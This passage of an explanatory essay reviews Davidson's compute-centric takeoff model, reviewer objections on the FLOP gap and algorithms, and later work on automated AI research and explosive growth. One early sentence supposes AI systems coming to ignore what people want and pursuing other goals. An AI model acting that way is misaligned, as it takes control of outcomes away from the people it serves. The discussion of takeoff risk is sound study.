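However, Davidson's reply deals with scarce resources, not with people who already have enough. The reviewer suggested that such people might want more variety instead of more goods. Innovation could then continue and people could become happier, while output per person grew slowly or not at all. Vollrath made a similar argument about demand, but he used it to doubt that explosive growth would happen. The reviewer applied it only to the period after decades of such growth. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* likewise separates the question of whether growth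 could accelerate from how long the acceleration could last, and it leaves the second question open.

The calculation might also affect how governments deal with displaced workers. The reviewer and Korinek had both been considering how to steer innovation toward technologies that help workers rather than replace them, partly to avoid inequality and the unrest it can cause. But if full automation could bring everyone to the highest possible consumption within a few decades, the reviewer wrote, it might be better to let it happen and redistribute income in the meantime. Redistribution would also give people who lose their jobs less reason to resist. This approach depends on great confidence that the transition will be short and that the owners of the machines will share what they produce.

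The reviewer's calculation assumes that people remain in charge and own all the output, but the reviewer was not sure that they would. AI systems that came to ignore what people want might look for ideas that serve goals other than growth.

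## The compute-centric takeoff model and its reviews

In 2021 Davidson mostly assumed that AI could one day replace human workers and asked what would happen to growth. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, studies how quickly AI would gain that ability. He estimates the length of takeoff, the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work to AI that could automate all of it, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He calculates that AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. A task counts as automatable once organisations could hand it to AI within a year if they made that a priority, so takeoff can finish before most organisations have handed the work over.

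### From investment to automation

Davidson measures computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations by a computer. He assumes that with enough FLOP, researchers could have trained an AI capable of all cognitive work using the algorithms of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount they need. This lets him combine all progress into one number, the effective compute in the largest training run:

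effective compute = quality of algorithms × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The simulation then repeats these steps:

1. Investors spend more on research and on training AI. Davidson assumes that spending speeds up once AI can automate 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up" to its potential.
2. Researchers improve chips and algorithms, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
3. Better chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets raise the effective compute in the largest training run.
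4. The new AI can do a larger share of tasks.
5. AI takes over those tasks in research and in the rest of the economy. Research speeds up, and higher output pays for still larger training runs.

Epoch AI programmed the model and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, presents a website where anyone can change the inputs and see the results.

The strength of step 5 depends on how well tasks substitute for one another, as it did in Davidson's exchange with Jones. With the elasticity of substitution of 2/3 that he used there, and with people moving to the remaining tasks, automating half of all research tasks speeds up research at most eightfold, and automating three quarters speeds it up at most 64-fold. At the elasticity of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, automating three quarters would speed up research at most about sevenfold.

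The supply of equipment also limits how much AI can raise output. Davidson guesses that if AI could do every cognitive task and companies could run unlimited copies, output would rise only about sixfold until the economy built more equipment. He guesses that chip research would speed up about 100-fold. In research on algorithms, the scarce equipment is the chips used to run experiments.

### Growth theory and guesses about AI

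Davidson took the structure of the model from growth economics, but had to supply many of the numbers himself.

| Input | Davidson's best guess | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to chip research | 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending | Semi-endogenous growth model, past data |
| Return to research on algorithms | 1.25 doublings of quality for each doubling of cumulative spending | The same kind of model, weaker data |
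| Elasticity between tasks | 2/3 | Standard model of automation, weakly relevant evidence |
| Computation for full automation | 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Cotra's framework, which draws on biology |
| FLOP gap | 10,000-fold, plausibly anywhere from 10-fold to 100-million-fold | Judgement, from AI systems and brains |
| Growth in research effort after "wake-up" | 17% a year for chips, 25% for algorithms | Judgement, partly from past research booms |

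The FLOP gap is the ratio of the training computation needed for full automation to that needed at the start of takeoff. Davidson's best guesses for these amounts are 10^36 and 10^32 FLOP. The largest training run he mentions used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Takeoff could be fast even though ideas are getting harder to find, because returns to research differ between industries. Bloom and co-authors' data imply a return of 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. Davidson's figure is about four times as high for algorithms and about 16 times as high for chips. An economy with poor returns to research overall can therefore contain an AI industry that improves very quickly, as Vollrath's argument about AI in research requires. However, Davidson calls his estimate of past spending on algorithms "shaky". He also assumes that algorithms double in quality only every two and a half years, though most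 measurements he found suggested one to two years.

When Davidson varied the inputs one at a time, the computation needed for full automation affected the length of takeoff most, followed by the FLOP gap. Neither number comes from economics, so a growth economist could accept every equation in the model and still have no opinion on how long takeoff will last.

Investment is another weak point, because Davidson sets its growth by hand instead of modeling why investors would spend more. In a review of Epoch AI's later GATE model, Ryan Greenblatt thought GATE better represents how companies earn money from AI and invest it in more chip factories.

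### A takeoff of about three years

Davidson begins with a version that leaves out help from AI. After "wake-up", effective compute at first grows about fivefold a year, partly because developers devote a rising share of the world's AI chips to the largest training run. Once that share stops rising, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year. Crossing a 10,000-fold gap then takes about eight years. The fuller calculations give different answers:

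| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple model without automation | 8 years |
| Full model without automation | 12 years |
| Full model with automation, best-guess inputs | 5 years |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varying inputs | 3 years |

The median is shorter than the best-guess result for two reasons. Davidson discarded combinations of inputs that implied AI could already automate a noticeable part of the economy, which narrowed the typical gap to about 2,000-fold. He also allowed for the possibility in the simulations that AI research is easier to automate than other work.

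In the simulations, takeoff has a 10% chance of taking less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of taking more than 12.5. After adjusting for what the model leaves out, Davidson kept the median at three years but widened this range to 0.3–20 years. The simulations' median date for full automation is 2043. If full automation typically needed about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date would be about 2034 and the median takeoff would last 1.7 years.

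Progress in the model can be very fast without a sudden breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

In the model's median results, gross world product is doubling every 21 years a decade before full automation, an ordinary growth rate of about 3% a year. Growth rises to about 9% five years before full automation and about 33% two years before, which is above Davidson's threshold for explosive growth. He warns that these rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. The objections that Jones and Vollrath raised in 2021 apply far more to the growth forecast than to the three-year takeoff, which concerns only what AI can do.

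### The published review

Davidson again sent reviewers a list of questions, but only one completed form, *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, appears to be public. It doesn't name the reviewer, who gave permission to be named. The reviewer follows machine learning research very closely and mentions no background in economics. Most of the form concerns AI rather than growth theory.

No economist's review of the 2023 report appears to be public. Davidson thanks three reviewers of his 2021 report, Korinek, Growiec and Aschenbrenner, for feedback, but without their comments readers can't tell which of the model's economic assumptions they accepted.

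The reviewer found the report thoughtful and close to the best that this kind of analysis can do, but compared it to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1750 without knowing about electricity or aircraft. The reviewer expected reality to differ substantially from the model and saw a good chance that takeoff would come sooner and go faster. The reviewer thought a new way of prompting or designing AI systems might be enough to complete the takeoff within a few years. The model would not capture such a discovery, because it assumes that better algorithms only increase what each FLOP can achieve. The reviewer also distrusted estimates of the brain's computation, which partly determine the model's training requirement, and thought AI might match the brain with far less computation.

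Kannegieter, by contrast, argued for later dates than Davidson's. Kannegieter also thought that takeoff could be slower than Davidson predicted if his model is broadly right, because he might have underestimated the FLOP gap.

### Evidence for the FLOP gap

The reviewer rated this as one of the most serious problems. The gap is the distance from the easiest valuable task for AI to the hardest, but some of Davidson's evidence was about how much more computation AI needs to go from weak to strong human performance within a single field. AI had already passed the best human players at Go when it could barely begin other kinds of work. The distance from beginner to champion at Go is therefore weak evidence of the distance from Go to the hardest office job. The beginner-to-champion distance can also be too wide, because only the best Go players earn a living from the game.

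The reviewer preferred evidence that compares different tasks. Davidson had found that language models were likely to master some standard tests with about 10,000 times less computation than others. The reviewer accepted this comparison but treated the gap as a minimum, because tasks in the economy vary more than those in a set of language tests. The gap would be wider if AI had to learn some work by trial and error, which can take much more computation than learning from text.

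Davidson also used brain size to estimate the gap. On his figures, a brain 10% bigger goes with about 5 extra IQ points, and he extrapolated "heroically" from this to a brain ten times bigger with 120 extra points. This suggested a gap of only 10-fold to 100-fold. The reviewer saw this too as a minimum, possibly a very loose one, because some tasks are much harder for AI than for people for reasons unrelated to IQ.

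The reviewer thought Davidson was wrongly averaging minimums when he combined his evidence on the gap. If one piece of evidence shows that the gap is at least 100-fold and another that it is at least 10,000-fold, an estimate of 1,000-fold contradicts the second. The published summary says the gap is probably wider than the language tests suggest, but still settles on 10,000-fold, partly because a much wider gap seemed inconsistent with the evidence on brains. The reviewer's objection therefore still applies to the published estimate.

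Each additional factor of ten in the gap adds roughly two and a half years to takeoff before AI starts to help. But if the requirement for full automation stays the same, a wider gap also means that AI can do 20% of tasks with less computation. AI then starts speeding up research earlier, so full automation arrives sooner.

### Whether better chips and better algorithms simply multiply

In Davidson's formula, making an algorithm twice as good has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, however many chips a developer has. The reviewer thought that better algorithms might gain more from additional computation. The best evidence came from a 2021 study by Droppo and Elibol, which found that the advantage of transformers, the design behind modern language models, over an older design called the LSTM grew with the amount of computation. By the reviewer's calculation, Davidson's formula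 would underestimate this advantage by a factor of about 150 if training runs grew from 10^24 to 10^36 FLOP. Three more improvements of that kind would make the error several million-fold.

Later evidence supports the pattern the reviewer described. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and co-authors, who estimated that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the largest scale. The effect on takeoff is less clear. If companies keep adding chips, the simple formula understates their gains, and takeoff could be faster. But if computing stops growing and better algorithms help only on larger training runs, a burst of automated research could produce excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use, which could make takeoff slower.

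The reviewer also wanted the standard version of the model to let developers run an AI for longer instead of training a larger one. An AI that produces 100 answers and picks the best can sometimes match a much bigger model. Davidson reports that including this trade-off brings full automation forward by about five years. The reviewer's own analysis suggested that longer runs could replace at most about a 1,000-fold increase in training computation.

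### Delays and tests against past data

Companies need time to put a new technology to use. Davidson allows for this indirectly, by assuming a narrower FLOP gap than he otherwise would. The reviewer doubted that this could reproduce the effect of a delay, especially on runaway growth. Roodman had similarly said that output in his own model could become enormous but not infinite if new technology took time to spread.

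Davidson lists the missing delays among the model's limitations and lengthens his personal estimate of takeoff by about 30% to account for them and other practical obstacles. He expects shorter delays in AI research and chip production than in products for the public, which face more regulation and distrust. This is reasonable for algorithms, which a company can test on its own computers, but less so for chips, because a new factory takes years to build. In the median results, chips' performance per dollar doubles in about four months by the last year before full automation. A model with realistic delays would probably not produce such fast growth.

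The reviewer also wanted Davidson to test the model. Davidson could start it in 2012 and compare its forecast with the next ten years, although he had partly chosen its inputs to fit that period. Alternatively, he could identify surprising predictions for the near future.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gathers estimates that allow a rough check of one part of Davidson's model. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and algorithms have improved about threefold a year, so effective compute has grown about 12- to 15-fold a year. Davidson expected it to grow fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold a year later. At the observed pace, AI developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in about three and a half years without help from automation, compared with his eight years.

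So Davidson was too cautious about speed, and the reviewer was right that progress could be faster. The comparison is still limited, because most of the data come from before 2025 and spending on training can't grow this fast indefinitely. It also can't show whether the gap is 10,000-fold, which was the reviewer's main concern.

### The software loop after full automation

Davidson expects AI to surpass people by a wide margin less than a year after it can do all cognitive work. People were already doubling the quality of algorithms about once a year (he cautiously assumed a slower rate in his model). Fully capable AI would increase the effort going into algorithms more than tenfold, so the next doubling might take a month or less. After that, progress could keep accelerating even without more chips.

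Whether progress speeds up depends on the return to research on algorithms. If AI does all of this research on a fixed number of chips, doubling the algorithms' efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up if the return is above 1. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual test, which infers the return from past growth rates.

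Davidson's value of 1.25 is above the threshold of 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also concludes that algorithms have probably improved faster than research effort has grown. (Davidson later worked at Forethought, a research organisation.) But 1.25 is close enough to 1 that a small error in the estimate could change the conclusion.

When the return is above 1, how quickly progress would accelerate also depends on λ, the exponent on the number of researchers in the idea equation. With a return of 1.3 and a λ of 1, each doubling in the efficiency of algorithms would make progress about 17% faster. If λ were 0.3 because AI researchers mostly duplicated one another's work, each doubling would make progress only about 5% faster at the same return. In Davidson's own tests, λ was the third most important influence on the length of takeoff.

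AI could speed up its own development in three ways, by improving algorithms, designing better chips or helping to build more chip factories. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* puts the chance that each feedback loop could sustain acceleration on its own at about 50% for algorithms, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are judgements, and the two loops with the higher probabilities are the ones that depend on laboratories and factories.

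### The 2026 growth model

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin, Korinek and a fourth author, applies Korinek's rule about accumulable inputs to an economy with several kinds of research. They show that growth becomes explosive, by which they mean that its rate keeps rising, when two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the technological loop, progress in one field helps research in others, and in the economic loop, higher output funds more research.

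An earlier version contains a condition that anyone can check by hand. In slides from April 2025, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, calculate that growth explodes if

0.5 × f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_h > 1

Each f is the share of human work that AI has taken over: f_A in general research, f_Y in the production of goods and services, f_S in research on software and f_h in research on chips. The weights mostly reflect the return to research in each field. For software, the slides give a return of 0.825 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.3 for other programs, which they round to 1.

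Automating all software research gives a total of 1, the threshold for an explosion. If AI also does 5% of the work everywhere else, the total rises to about 1.33. With the lower return for Stockfish, the total would be about 1.15. Chip research accounts for most of the increase, because 5% automation there adds 0.25. On these numbers, automating just over a fifth of chip research would cause an explosion without any other automation.

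That last result depends heavily on the return of 5 for chips. That figure comes from decades of extraordinarily fast improvement in chips, and Davidson's 2023 report already mentions, as part of the case for a slow takeoff, that the returns to hardware research may be dying out. If the return for chips were 1, automating 5% of the work outside software would add only about 0.13. Growth would still explode with the rounded software return of 1, but not with Stockfish's return.

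The slides also make bottlenecks milder than Davidson's 2023 model does. They use an elasticity of substitution of 1 between AI and people, so unlimited AI could raise research without limit even if it did only 5% of the work. In the 2023 model, unlimited AI in 5% of tasks would raise research by less than 17%. The 2026 paper responds to the objection about bottlenecks by showing that they don't prevent an explosion if AI spreads to new tasks fast enough. The pace of automation is still in dispute, as it was in the earlier debate about bottlenecks.

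In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. The simulation assumes this automation and doesn't predict when it will happen, so the result doesn't commit Korinek to Davidson's dates. His work on the paper does show that at least one of the 2021 reviewers considers the mechanism worth modelling in detail.

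### Whether the loop already sustains itself

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper, tries to measure the loop. Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, wrote it with eight co-authors, including Halperin and Philip Trammell, another of the 2021 reviewers. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI can keep speeding up its own progress while the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stay fixed.

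They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. Their estimates imply that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the score. They also take the return to research to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. The loop then sustains itself if each additional point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, a gain of 4.5 points nearly doubles research productivity, which is about enough to double algorithmic efficiency again in the same time.

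The best available figure is lower. In a 2026 survey, engineers at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Claude models made them four times as productive. The company's best model had gained 16 points since February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. At that rate, the loop is a little over half as strong as it would need to be. AI progress is still fast because companies keep adding chips and researchers.

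Cunningham and his co-authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A separate METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, which would be only 2–4% per point over the same 16 points. Engineers' productivity also overstates the effect on research as a whole, since research needs computing as well as labour. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect of each new point has probably been growing.

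The threshold is uncertain too. The authors use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite a newer estimate, by Anson Ho, of tenfold a year. At tenfold, with the same growth in research inputs, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and a gain of 9% a point would already exceed it. But research inputs may also have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The authors' conclusion that the loop does not yet sustain itself is therefore reasonable but far from certain.

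Other evidence also suggests that AI is becoming more useful in research. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about AI research with those of human researchers, models released in 2025 did better half the time and the newer Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% probability that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, while the median forecaster with a strong record gave 8%.

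The main obstacles would be familiar to Jones. In 2024, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs, so extra AI researchers might have to wait for chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also warns that limits on computing and data could slow progress. Some improvements have low limits too. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed by using the rest.

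Treating better AI as a larger number of researchers also creates a problem. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the standard model of the loop implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who helped create OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper therefore separates efficiency, which lets the same chips do more of the research that AI can already do, from capability, which lets AI do new kinds of research. Davidson's 2023 model partly avoids this problem because the share of tasks that AI can do rises with effective compute. The 2025 slides treat that share as fixed, so they can't show whether AI would learn to do what only the best researchers can do now.

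Finally, AI might speed up its own development without doing much for the wider economy. Cunningham and his co-authors consider this the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term, because computers can check the results of coding and mathematics much more easily than those of most other work. AI could then become far better at improving algorithms while people remained essential in medicine, construction or management. Takeoff by Davidson's definition would be incomplete, and the economy would still face the bottlenecks that Jones and Vollrath described.
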